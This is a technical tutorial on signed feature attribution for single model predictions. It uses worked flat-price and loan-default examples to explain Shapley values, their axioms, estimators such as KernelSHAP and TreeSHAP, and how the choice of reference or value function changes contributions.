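# Feature attribution for individual predictions: calculating and presenting positive and negative contributions

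## What a positive or negative contribution is

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by splitting it into signed numbers, one for each piece of information the model received about the case. A positive number means that the information raised the output, and a negative number means that it lowered the output, always compared with some other case or group of cases. The technique is mostly useful for models that nobody can interpret directly, such as deep neural networks or large ensembles of decision trees.

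A model here is a function that takes numbers or categories and returns a number. A computer has worked out the function from past examples, without a programmer writing it. Each input is a *feature*, such as an applicant's income or the floor area of a flat. The output for one case is called the *prediction*, even if it has nothing to do with the future. It may be a price in euros, a probability, or a score on a scale the developer chose. A *contribution* is the signed number that a method assigns to one feature for one prediction, in the same units as the output.

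### Contributions in a linear model

The easiest model to explain is a linear one, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. Take an invented model of flat prices:

price = €40,000 + €5,000 × floor area in m² − €10,000 × distance from the centre in km

For a flat of 50 m² that lies 3 km from the centre of town, the model predicts a price of €260,000. Multiplying each coefficient by the flat's value for that feature gives +€250,000 for floor area and −€30,000 for distance. These products measure the difference from a flat of zero square metres in the exact centre, which doesn't exist. Anyone who asks why this flat costs what it does is comparing it with ordinary flats, so contributions should be measured from an ordinary flat instead.

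Suppose, then, that the average flat in the data has 60 m² and lies 5 km from the centre. The model prices it at €290,000, which is €30,000 more than the flat in question, and the difference splits without remainder. Ten square metres less, at €5,000 each, make a contribution of −€50,000 for floor area. Two kilometres less, at €10,000 each, make +€20,000 for distance. In general:

contribution of a feature = coefficient × (its value in this case − its value in the reference)

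The fixed €40,000 is the same for both flats and drops out of the difference.

Neither sign here matches the sign of its coefficient. More floor area always raises the price in this model, but floor area has a negative contribution because this flat has less of it than the average one. If the same flat is compared with a 40 m² studio that lies 2 km out, which the model prices at €220,000, floor area contributes +€50,000 and distance −€10,000. Both signs have reversed, although the flat, the model and the prediction are the same. "Floor area lowered the price" is therefore incomplete unless it also says what the flat was compared with.

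That standard of comparison is the *reference*, also called the baseline or background. It can be a single case or a whole population. The *base value* is the model's output for the reference case, or its average output over the reference population. In a linear model, the two are equal if the reference case has the population's average value for every feature, so the predicted price of the average flat equals the average predicted price of the flats. In other models they generally differ. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that every additive method needs a reference, even if its user never states one. The common choices they list include an input of all zeros, the population mean and cases drawn from the training data. A later section covers the consequences of this choice.

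### The sum

With a base value in hand, the explanation of a prediction takes this form:

prediction = base value + sum of the contributions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds on this additive form. It introduced SHAP, a family of methods (and a software package) that explains predictions with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. It also showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of this form. In such an explanation, the base value plus the contributions only has to approximate the prediction. If the contributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the base value, the method has the property of *completeness*, also known as efficiency or local accuracy.

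For linear models, Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the same contributions as above, measured from each feature's mean, but it wrongly uses the model's fixed term as the base value. In the flat example, that would make the prediction €40,000 − €30,000, or €10,000. The contributions and base value add up to the prediction only if the base value is the model's output at the feature means, which is €290,000 here. Christoph Molnar gives the correct derivation in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning.

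Molnar's own example also concerns a flat, but with a model of unspecified type. The model predicts €300,000 against an average of €310,000. A nearby park contributes +€30,000, the floor area +€10,000, the second-floor location nothing, and a ban on cats −€50,000. These contributions sum to −€10,000, the difference between the prediction and the average, but the total doesn't show how large each one is. A flat with four contributions near zero could have almost the same predicted price.

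In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) describe a positive contribution as one that goes towards increasing the model's output, such as a probability, score or rank, and a negative contribution as one that goes towards decreasing it.

### The loan example

The examples from here on use a second invented model, which a lender uses to estimate the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay). The model has three features: debt ratio (the share of income that goes on existing debts), income and credit history. It predicts a default risk of 20% for the reference applicant. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has a higher debt ratio, a lower income and a better credit history than the reference applicant, and the model predicts a risk of 45%.

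| | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 20% |
| Debt ratio | +20 percentage points | 40% |
| Income | +15 percentage points | 55% |
| Credit history | −10 percentage points | 45% |

The 40% and 55% in the right-hand column are running totals. The model did not predict either figure for anyone, and putting the rows in a different order would change them.

Positive contributions are unfavorable for this applicant because the model's output is the risk of default. If the lender's model reported the probability of repayment instead, the reference applicant would stand at 80% and this one at 55%, and the contributions would be −20, −15 and +10. The applicant and the lender's decision would be the same. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that their method also lets a user explain a prediction in terms of any class, such as survival or death, or default or repayment. A plus sign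 means that a feature raised the model's output, so readers need to know what the output measures to tell whether a contribution is favorable.

The lender's model does not have to be linear, so we cannot rely on coefficient times distance to calculate the contributions of +20, +15 and −10. The next section derives them.

A feature's contribution to one prediction is different from its general importance, which is an average over a dataset and often has no sign. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) describes one common method of measuring importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Income could rank first by that measure and still contribute nothing to the prediction for an applicant who earns exactly what the reference applicant earns.

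The applicant also can't tell from the numbers what to change. Molnar warns in *Shapley Values* that a positive contribution does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction. This point is easy to get wrong, so it needs its own section.

A contribution describes only the model's output, not a causal effect in the world. It does not show, for example, whether a higher salary would make this person more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causation among the major sources of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

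### From the model to the reader

The applicant will probably never see a table like the one above. After the model makes a prediction, an attribution method splits it into contributions. A person or program then shortens the list by keeping the largest contributions or adding related ones together. This step hardly matters with three features, but one of the datasets on which Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested their method, on heart arrhythmia, had 279. They conceded that producing a comprehensible explanation with a hundred or more features is a separate problem. Finally, the shortened list is presented as a bar chart or a few sentences of prose, now often written by a language model.

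An error can enter at any step, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Attribution faithfulness* is the degree to which the contributions reflect how the model computes its output, or how that output would change. *Text faithfulness* is the degree to which a written explanation states the signs, order and values of the contributions its writer was given. Charts can be assessed in the same way.

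Suppose the lender's model ignores income, but the attribution method still reports +15 for it. A letter that says "your income added 15 points to your risk" then has perfect text faithfulness but is wrong about the model. Now suppose the contributions are correct, but the letter says that a poor credit history counted against the application. Anyone with the list of contributions can catch that mistake without access to the model, because the list shows −10 for credit history.

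Attribution faithfulness is much harder to check. It requires access to the model and a decision about what the right answer would be, which depends on the reference and on what it means to withhold a feature from the model. Sarpong and Commey say that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. The example of the flat, whose two contributions both changed sign when the reference changed, suggests that they are right. If so, a contribution can be faithful only relative to choices that someone has made and ought to report.

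Contributions can be faithful in either sense even when the model is wrong. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a classifier on synthetic data in which every feature was irrelevant to the class. The classifier still found patterns, and the contributions showed them. The researchers reasonably counted this as a success, because the method is meant to reveal whatever a model has learned, including spurious patterns.

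### Evidence for and against, before SHAP

Charts that show the evidence for and against a classification are older than SHAP, which dates from 2017. They began with models whose predictions can be split into contributions with little extra work. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, multiplies one probability per feature. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, with a signed term for every feature. Doctors and statisticians could read these terms off a nomogram, a chart with one scale for each feature. Researchers had drawn nomograms for naive Bayes by 2004.

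Poulin and colleagues (2006), in *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers*, turned the idea into a general framework, ExplainD, for three kinds of additive model (naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines). Users could see the evidence behind a decision, test how changes to the data would affect it and, where possible, trace a piece of evidence back to its source. ExplainD ran inside Proteome Analyst, a working web service.

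Štrumbelj and Kononenko open their 2010 paper with a display of this sort for a passenger on the *Titanic*. A naive Bayes model predicts a 32% chance of survival without any information about the passenger, and 67% for this one. Being female makes the only positive contribution. Travelling third class makes a negative contribution, and being an adult makes a very slight one. (The bars are on a logarithmic scale, so they do not add up in percentage points.) A neural network gave the same woman a lower chance because third class had a much larger negative contribution in that model. The contributions describe how each model used her features, so they can differ between models even for the same passenger.

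Explaining a neural network requires a method that works on any model, because the network has no sum of logarithms from which to read the contributions. Two earlier attempts at such a method, both from 2008, hide one feature, measure how far the prediction moves on average, and call that the feature's contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with a small example, in which a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input leaves the output at 1, because the other suffices, so both contributions are zero. Yet with both inputs hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the expected output is only 3/4. The method attributes none of this 1/4 difference to either input.

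To address this, they examined a feature's effect alongside every possible subset of the other features, and they proved that the resulting contributions are Shapley values. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with bringing the idea to the explanation of single predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a preliminary paper by SHAP's inventors, explicitly extends the Štrumbelj method. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) report in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* that, for additive models, including linear ones, the general method is equivalent to the usual methods for such models.

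## The Shapley value: definition, axioms and calculation

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Each player receives the change in the group's earnings when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players and divide the difference between the prediction and the base value among them. For the loan applicant, this difference is 25 percentage points.

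The rule needs to know what the model would output if only some of the features were present. A set of features treated as present is a *coalition*, and the *value function*, written v, gives the model's output for each coalition. Three features make eight coalitions. For this applicant, let the value function be:

| Features present | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Debt ratio | 35% |
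| Income | 30% |
| Credit history | 15% |
| Debt ratio, income | 60% |
| Debt ratio, credit history | 25% |
| Income, credit history | 20% |
| All three | 45% |

The top row is the base value and the bottom row is the prediction. Most models can't run with income left blank, so filling in the six rows between them requires first deciding what "absent" means. The next section covers that decision, and this one takes the eight figures as given.

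### The average over orders

Start with no features and add debt ratio, then income, then credit history. The output goes from 20% to 35%, up to 60%, and back down to 45%. In this order debt ratio adds 15 points, income adds 25, and credit history takes off 15. If income comes before debt ratio, income adds only 10 points and debt ratio adds 30. The model reacts strongly to the two together, so whichever comes later gets more of the credit. Shapley's rule avoids choosing between the orders by using all six:

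| Order | Debt ratio | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, income, credit history | +15 | +25 | −15 |
| Debt ratio, credit history, income | +15 | +20 | −10 |
| Income, debt ratio, credit history | +30 | +10 | −15 |
| Credit history, debt ratio, income | +10 | +20 | −5 |
| Income, credit history, debt ratio | +25 | +10 | −10 |
| Credit history, income, debt ratio | +25 | +5 | −5 |
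| **Average** | **+20** | **+15** | **−10** |

Each row sums to 25 because each change starts from the output where the previous one ended, so the averages also sum to 25. Debt ratio's +20 is an average of changes between 10 and 30 points, and no single order produces exactly 20.

For n features there are n! orders, and the Shapley value of feature i, written φᵢ, is:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × sum over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

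Here S is the set of features that come before i in the order, and S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added.

### The same value as a weighted sum

The order of the features before i makes no difference to the change that i causes, so many of the n! terms are identical. In the table, debt ratio adds 15 points in both of the orders that begin with it, and 25 points in both of the orders that end with it. Grouping the terms by coalition gives the form that most papers print. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give both:

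φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The symbol |S| stands for the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S has one member and 1/3 if S has two. For debt ratio:

1/3 × 15 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 10 + 1/3 × 25 = 20

The equation for Shapley regression values in Lundberg and Lee's paper is a better one to program from than the later theorem that introduces SHAP. In the theorem, the coalitions already include feature i, but the printed weights are those for coalitions without it.

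### The axioms

An average over orders sounds fair, but so might other rules. The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it alone meets four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: the contributions sum to v(all features) − v(no features).
- *Symmetry*: if two features change the output equally whenever either joins the same coalition, their contributions are equal.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins, has a contribution of zero.
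- *Linearity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions for those two. Multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies the contributions by the same constant.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) states Shapley's theorem that a rule satisfies these four properties if and only if it is the Shapley value. Game theorists usually assume that a coalition with no members has a value of zero, but in the lender's model its value is 20%. As *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out, subtracting the empty coalition's value from every coalition's value leaves the differences between coalitions unchanged, so the theorem still applies.

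The loan example also shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Any value function is a sum of simple pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount once all the features in some group are present. Debt ratio alone adds 15 points, income alone adds 10, and credit history alone adds −5. Debt ratio and income together raise the risk by 40 points, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects, so that pair has an interaction piece of +15. The same subtraction gives −5 for debt ratio with credit history, −5 for income with credit history, and 0 for all three together. The seven pieces sum to 25.

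The axioms determine how each piece is split. Features outside the group get nothing because they are null players, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares sum to the piece's value by completeness. Linearity lets us add up a feature's shares of all the pieces. Debt ratio gets its own 15, half of the 15 it shares with income, and half of the −5 it shares with credit history, for a total of 15 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 20. Income gets 10 + 7.5 − 2.5 = 15, and credit history gets −5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −10. So a feature's Shapley value is its separate effect plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of.

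### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

Lundberg and Lee justify the same values with a different set of properties: local accuracy (completeness), missingness and consistency. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the explained case gets a contribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature's effect on the output grows or stays the same in every coalition, that feature's contribution must not fall. According to their theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties, and they conclude that methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

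As worded, the three properties don't quite single out the Shapley value. Suppose a method always adds features in the order debt ratio, income, credit history, and reports +15, +25 and −15. It has all three properties, because the contributions sum to 25, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature whose effect grows in every coalition never gets a lower contribution. But its results depend on each feature's place in a fixed list, which symmetry rules out. Lundberg and Lee rely on H. Peyton Young's 1985 theorem, which includes symmetry, but they say this condition is redundant in their setting. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) likewise derives uniqueness without assuming symmetry and lists it only as an additional property. Requiring symmetry closes the gap, and hardly anyone would object, since without it the answer can depend on the order of the columns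 in the data.

### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Shapley wrote his axioms for players who divide a payoff, and each needs a separate justification when the subject is a prediction.

Completeness makes the contributions add up to a total the reader can check, but it also imposes a sum on models that aren't additive. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether importance should be additive if features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. For a single prediction, it literally means that the feature moved the output by 7.2 units on average over all orders. This average need not match any change the model would actually make, as debt ratio's +20 shows.

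Symmetry is reasonable if nothing is known about how the features relate to one another. If something is known, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes dropping symmetry and using only the orders in which causes come before their effects, as Kumar and colleagues describe. The paper argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. Suppose the lender believes that low income causes high debt ratios, and keeps only the three orders in which income comes before debt ratio. Debt ratio's contribution rises from +20 to +26.7 and income's falls from +15 to +8.3, because all of the 15 points that the two produce together are now assigned to debt ratio. Credit history stays at −10. The result depends on a causal belief, and Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation.

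Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in the textbook's list. One good practical reason for it is that if a lender averages the outputs of two models, linearity guarantees that an applicant's contributions for the combined model are the averages of her contributions for each. This is useful because many successful models are sums or averages of hundreds of decision trees. The guarantee does not apply if the lender instead takes the higher of two risk estimates.

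Kumar and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies every axiom except linearity by giving null players zero and dividing the total equally among the other players. For the loan applicant, this rule would assign +8.3 each to debt ratio, income and credit history, even though credit history lowers the predicted risk in every coalition it joins. Without linearity or a replacement for it, then, the axioms don't guarantee the right sign even for a feature whose effect always has the same direction. Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity seems necessary if contributions are to be at all informative about an additive model.

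They object that for other models the Shapley value can be just as uninformative as the equal split. For example, if a model multiplies its features, and these are independent with an average of zero, the expected output is zero whenever any feature is absent. If the features of one case are 1, 2 and 50, the output is 100 and each feature gets +33.3, although one is fifty times as large as another. A defender can reply that equal shares are correct for what the method measures, because removing any one of the three features reduces the expected output to zero.

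That reply is sound, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which change would affect the output most. Adding 1 to the feature with the value 1 doubles the product, while adding 1 to the feature with the value 50 raises it by only 2%.

*Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) sets out Young's theorem, which replaces linearity and the null player axiom with *marginality*. This requires that a feature get the same contribution in two games if it changes the output by the same amounts in both. Marginality is easier to defend for explanations, since income's contribution should depend only on what income does to the output. The equal split violates it, because credit history's +8.3 would grow if debt ratio alone became more harmful. However, marginality leads to the same Shapley values, so it doesn't change the answer for the product model, which some may have found unhelpful.

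Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match people's intuitions. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only one of fever and cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In another, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and shared a prize equal to their highest score, $5. Participants divided the score among the symptoms, or the money among the men. Their most common answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the results of two rival methods. The Shapley values were +1 for each symptom when both were present, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. This evidence is modest, because the tasks had only 30 and 52 participants and the games were small enough to work out by hand.

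Some objections to Shapley values concern uses other than explaining individual predictions. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy counterexamples to argue that the axioms may work against someone choosing which features to keep in a model. If a dataset records income both monthly and annually, symmetry can give the two columns equal credit, but the model needs only one of them. Equal credit is not a fault when explaining a single prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises an objection based on logic, which a later section discusses.

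### Unique for one value function

All these uniqueness theorems start from a given value function v, so two analysts who fill in the middle rows of the loan table differently will get different Shapley values, and both sets will satisfy every axiom. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the axioms give guarantees about v rather than about the model, which is what users want. For example, a feature that the model ignores may still change v if it carries information about other features, and then it isn't a null player. The paper also reports large failures of linearity in a diabetes-prediction task, even for an ensemble of two small trees.

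The list of features is another choice. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the attributions if the value function treats knowing one copy as knowing both. If we leave credit history out of the loan example for simplicity, the outputs are 20, 35, 30 and 60, so debt ratio gets +22.5 and income gets +17.5. If income is then entered twice, as a monthly and an annual figure, debt ratio rises to +25 and the two income columns get +7.5 each, or 15 together. The redundant column has reduced income's total credit by 2.5 points, although the applicant and the prediction are the same.

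### Why exact calculation is expensive

An exact calculation with three features needs eight values of v, and each additional feature doubles that number. Thirty features need 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the arrhythmia dataset with 279 features would need roughly 10⁸⁴. A single value can take many runs of the model. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) averaged the output over 50 background cases for each coalition in their tests on tabular data. At that rate, one exact explanation with thirty features would take more than 50 billion runs.

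Software therefore either estimates the values from a small share of the coalitions or exploits what it knows about the model's structure.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator draws orders at random. It works as follows:

1. Start from the base value and put the features in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time and record how much each changes the output.
3. Repeat with new random orders.
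4. Average the recorded changes for each feature.

One order of thirty features takes 29 new evaluations of v, since the empty and full coalitions are the same every time. A hundred orders take about 2,900. The estimates always sum to the right total, even after a single order, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual estimates are accurate. For example, the first row of the loan table sums to the correct total of 25, but its estimates are off by 5 points for debt ratio, 10 for income and 5 for credit history.

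### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the averaging into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that the base value plus the numbers for the features in a coalition comes as close as possible to v, across all coalitions. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. For the others, it minimizes the squared errors, weighted by:

weight of S = (n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

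With these weights, the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues trace the underlying theorem to 1988 work on game theory.

In the loan example, all six intermediate coalitions have a weight of 1/3. The contributions +20, +15 and −10 give a risk of 40% for debt ratio alone, where v is 35%, and 55% for debt ratio with income, where v is 60%. The estimate for each of the six coalitions is off by exactly 5 points, and no other three numbers that sum to 25 give a smaller total squared error. With more features, the weights differ greatly. With 15, a coalition of one feature has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven, because a single feature's effect is clearest in nearly empty and nearly full coalitions.

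In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of coalitions and fits the regression to those. Each evaluation helps to estimate every feature's Shapley value, and Lundberg and Lee found that this gave more accurate estimates than earlier sampling methods for the same number of evaluations.

Sampling can be improved with little extra computation by evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this *paired sampling* helps because Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for coalitions and for their complements. In the loan example, debt ratio alone gives 35% and the other two features together give 20%, a difference of 15 percentage points. Because the lender's model has no interaction among all three features, debt ratio's contribution minus the combined contribution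 of the other two is also exactly 15. All three contributions sum to 25, so debt ratio's contribution is (25 + 15) / 2 = 20. This calculation takes four evaluations instead of eight. Interactions among three or more features generally leave some error.

### TreeSHAP

Decision trees don't require sampling. A tree applies a series of tests to each case and gives the same output to all cases that end up in the same leaf. Suppose a leaf has an output of 60% for cases with a high debt ratio and a low income. In the training data, 30% of cases have a high debt ratio, and half of these also have a low income. Our applicant has both.

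In its original form, TreeSHAP follows the applicant's own branch where the tree splits on a present feature. Where the tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each. This leaf contributes 60 points to the output if both features are present, 30 if only debt ratio is, 18 if only income is, and 9 if neither is. These four figures give Shapley values of +31.5 for debt ratio and +19.5 for income. TreeSHAP adds up such values over all the leaves and trees, which linearity permits.

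The calculation stays short even for a leaf with many features on its path, because each feature multiplies the leaf's share by its own factor (2 for income and 10/3 for debt ratio). *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortcut for games of this kind, which treats each feature as arriving at a random time between 0 and 1. If debt ratio arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, which gives its average factor at that time. Multiplying these averages and integrating over t replaces the sum over coalitions. For debt ratio, the result is 9 × (10/3 − 1) × 1.5 = 31.5, where 1.5 is income's factor averaged over all times. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves instead of doubling with each added feature.

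TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for its own value function. Another version of the algorithm replaces absent features with values from reference cases and can give different contributions for the same tree.

### Accuracy and cost of recent estimators

Most recent estimators for other models build on the regression idea but fit a more flexible function than a sum. LeverageSHAP (2025) keeps KernelSHAP's linear fit but improves the choice of coalitions. RegressionMSR (2025) fits an ensemble of trees to the sampled values, calculates the ensemble's Shapley values, and corrects for the remaining error. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP uses trees to find the most important interactions and includes them in a regression on the paired differences.

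Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight models, using about 100 evaluations of v per feature. Some of the mean squared errors are shown below. They are comparable only within a column, because the models' outputs have different scales.

| Estimator | Film reviews (14 features) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) | Crime (101) | Average rank, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
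| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 | 5.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 | 2.62 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 | 1.50 |

On the health survey, OddSHAP's squared error is about one sixtieth that of permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations. But RegressionMSR was more accurate on the film reviews, and a method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features was more accurate on the cancer data. That method did much worse on neural networks, where large interactions remain active. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP falls back on the values of its tree ensemble.

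ShapleyOG, by Rundel and colleagues, uses the results so far to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. They tested it on 15 models with 13 to 111 features. Averaged over the 14 models with a full range of budgets, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it needed up to about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Choosing the coalitions added less than a minute for budgets up to 1,024 evaluations, but about a quarter of an hour at 8,192 for the larger models. For a given accuracy, OddSHAP is faster if one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, and ShapleyOG is faster if it takes a tenth of a second or more. An earlier adaptive method needed up to 23 hours for a single run of 2,048 evaluations. The OddSHAP and ShapleyOG papers both report the inventors' own tests, and Fumagalli and Witter worked on both papers.

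Errors also become harder to measure as models grow. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) reports that its estimator improves accuracy on six real-world benchmarks without substantially more computation. Exact values were infeasible to compute for games with 50 players, so the benchmark treated a separate estimate from 200,000 evaluations as the truth. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which presents a fast method for trees and similar models, checks accuracy on its largest models by measuring how far the sum of the contributions is from the correct total. An exact method must pass this check, but wrong contributions can pass it too, as the single order in the loan example shows.

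### When the sign is uncertain

The average error of sampled estimates is a poor guide to whether their signs are right, since an error too small to change the sign of a large contribution can reverse the sign of a small one. Sampling can't reverse the sign of credit history in the loan example, because all six orders give it a negative change. It can reverse the sign of a feature that raises the output in some orders and lowers it in others. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, fever adds 5 points if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after cough. Its Shapley value is +1, but a single random order has an even chance of giving −3.

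Suppose a larger version of the lender's model also uses the applicant's years at her current address. This feature adds 4 points to the risk in half of all orders and subtracts 3 in the other half, so its exact contribution is +0.5. An estimate from 10 random orders has a 38% chance of being negative. With 100 orders the chance is still about 7%, and with 1,000 it is negligible.

Suppose the ten orders include four increases and six decreases. The estimate is then −0.2, which a bar chart would show as a short bar on the favorable side. Adding an interval would show that the sign is uncertain. The standard error is the standard deviation of the recorded changes divided by the square root of the number of orders, or 3.6 / √10 = 1.1 points. The usual 95% interval runs from about −2.8 to +2.4, so ten orders aren't enough to determine whether the feature raised or lowered the risk. An interval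 centered on the true +0.5 would exclude zero only after about 190 orders. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many orders.

This formula works for permutation sampling because the orders are independent draws. For KernelSHAP and its successors, a user can run the estimator several times with different random samples and look at the spread of the estimates. Lundberg and Lee did this 200 times for each sample size and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles. ShapleyOG measures uncertainty in a single run by returning a normal distribution for each contribution. A mean of +0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35 would imply a 92% probability that the contribution is positive. Rundel and colleagues evaluate their method on the error of its estimates and its running time, neither of which shows whether these distributions have the right width.

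Such an interval covers only the error from sampling orders or coalitions. More sampling narrows it around the Shapley value for the chosen value function, but a different reference could move the whole interval to the other side of zero.

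## Compared with what: missing features and reference cases

The six intermediate outputs in the loan table depend on what replaces the missing features. Any replacement a method uses becomes part of the reference it compares the case with.

### Three value functions

Let f be the model, x_S the explained case's values for the features in a coalition S, and r_rest another case's values for all the remaining features. Three rules for v(S) are common:

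- *Single reference*: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest), where r is one chosen case.
- *Marginal*: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, r_rest) over every case r in a reference population.
- *Conditional*: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, r_rest) over only those cases r that have the values x_S themselves. In the usual notation, this is E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose only the applicant's income is present. With a single reference, the model runs once, on her income combined with the reference applicant's debt ratio and credit history. Under the marginal rule, it runs on her income combined with the debt ratio and credit history of each past applicant in turn, and v is the average output. The conditional rule averages over only the past applicants with her income. If people with low incomes tend to have high debt ratios, the conditional average is higher than the marginal one, and the conditional rule attributes part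 of the debt ratio's effect to income.

The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional average, then assumed independence so that they could calculate the marginal average instead. They also assumed that the model is linear, which let them replace the marginal average with a single reference case of feature means. Real features are rarely independent, so researchers have argued since then about whether the definition or the calculation was right.

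Papers don't use the names of these rules consistently. Many call the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold" and the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold". But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal structure of the data, which can give different results from the marginal rule. The formula is therefore a more reliable way than the name to tell which rule a paper uses.

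### A feature the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the two averages disagree. A model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, but outputs only x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the case being explained, both are 1.

| Features present | Marginal average | Conditional average |
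|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, adding x₂ never changes the average, so x₁ gets +0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Under the conditional rule, we can infer from x₂ being 1 that x₁ is also 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the average by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each +0.25. If both features were 0, x₂ would get −0.25, although the model doesn't use it.

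This also happens with real data. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of its ten features. The conditional rule gave non-zero contributions to the other seven.

The same problem can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no women. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the conditional rule gives +0.05 to being male and +0.05 to lifting, while the marginal rule gives +0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. An auditor who saw only the conditional figures would think that half his advantage came from his lifting ability.

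### The argument for each rule

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation should show how the output depends on the model's inputs.
2. The inputs cause the output, because the program calculates the output from them.
3. Changing one input leaves the other inputs as they were, even if the real quantities behind them are related.
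4. Absent inputs should therefore vary as they do in the population, regardless of the values of the present ones.

A clerk can change one input alone by typing a different income into the form and leaving the debt figure as it is, even though people with higher incomes often have different debts. Janzing and colleagues separate a person's actual features from the numbers that enter the program, and they intervene only on the numbers, so nobody has to know how income and debt affect each other in the world.

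The case for the conditional rule starts from an objection that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, report from earlier work, that marginal averages include "impossible data points":

1. An explanation should describe the model's behavior on cases that can occur.
2. Features depend on one another, so mixing values from different people produces some cases that can't occur, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years of credit history.
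3. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them can be almost anything.
4. Absent features should therefore take only values that occur together with the present ones.

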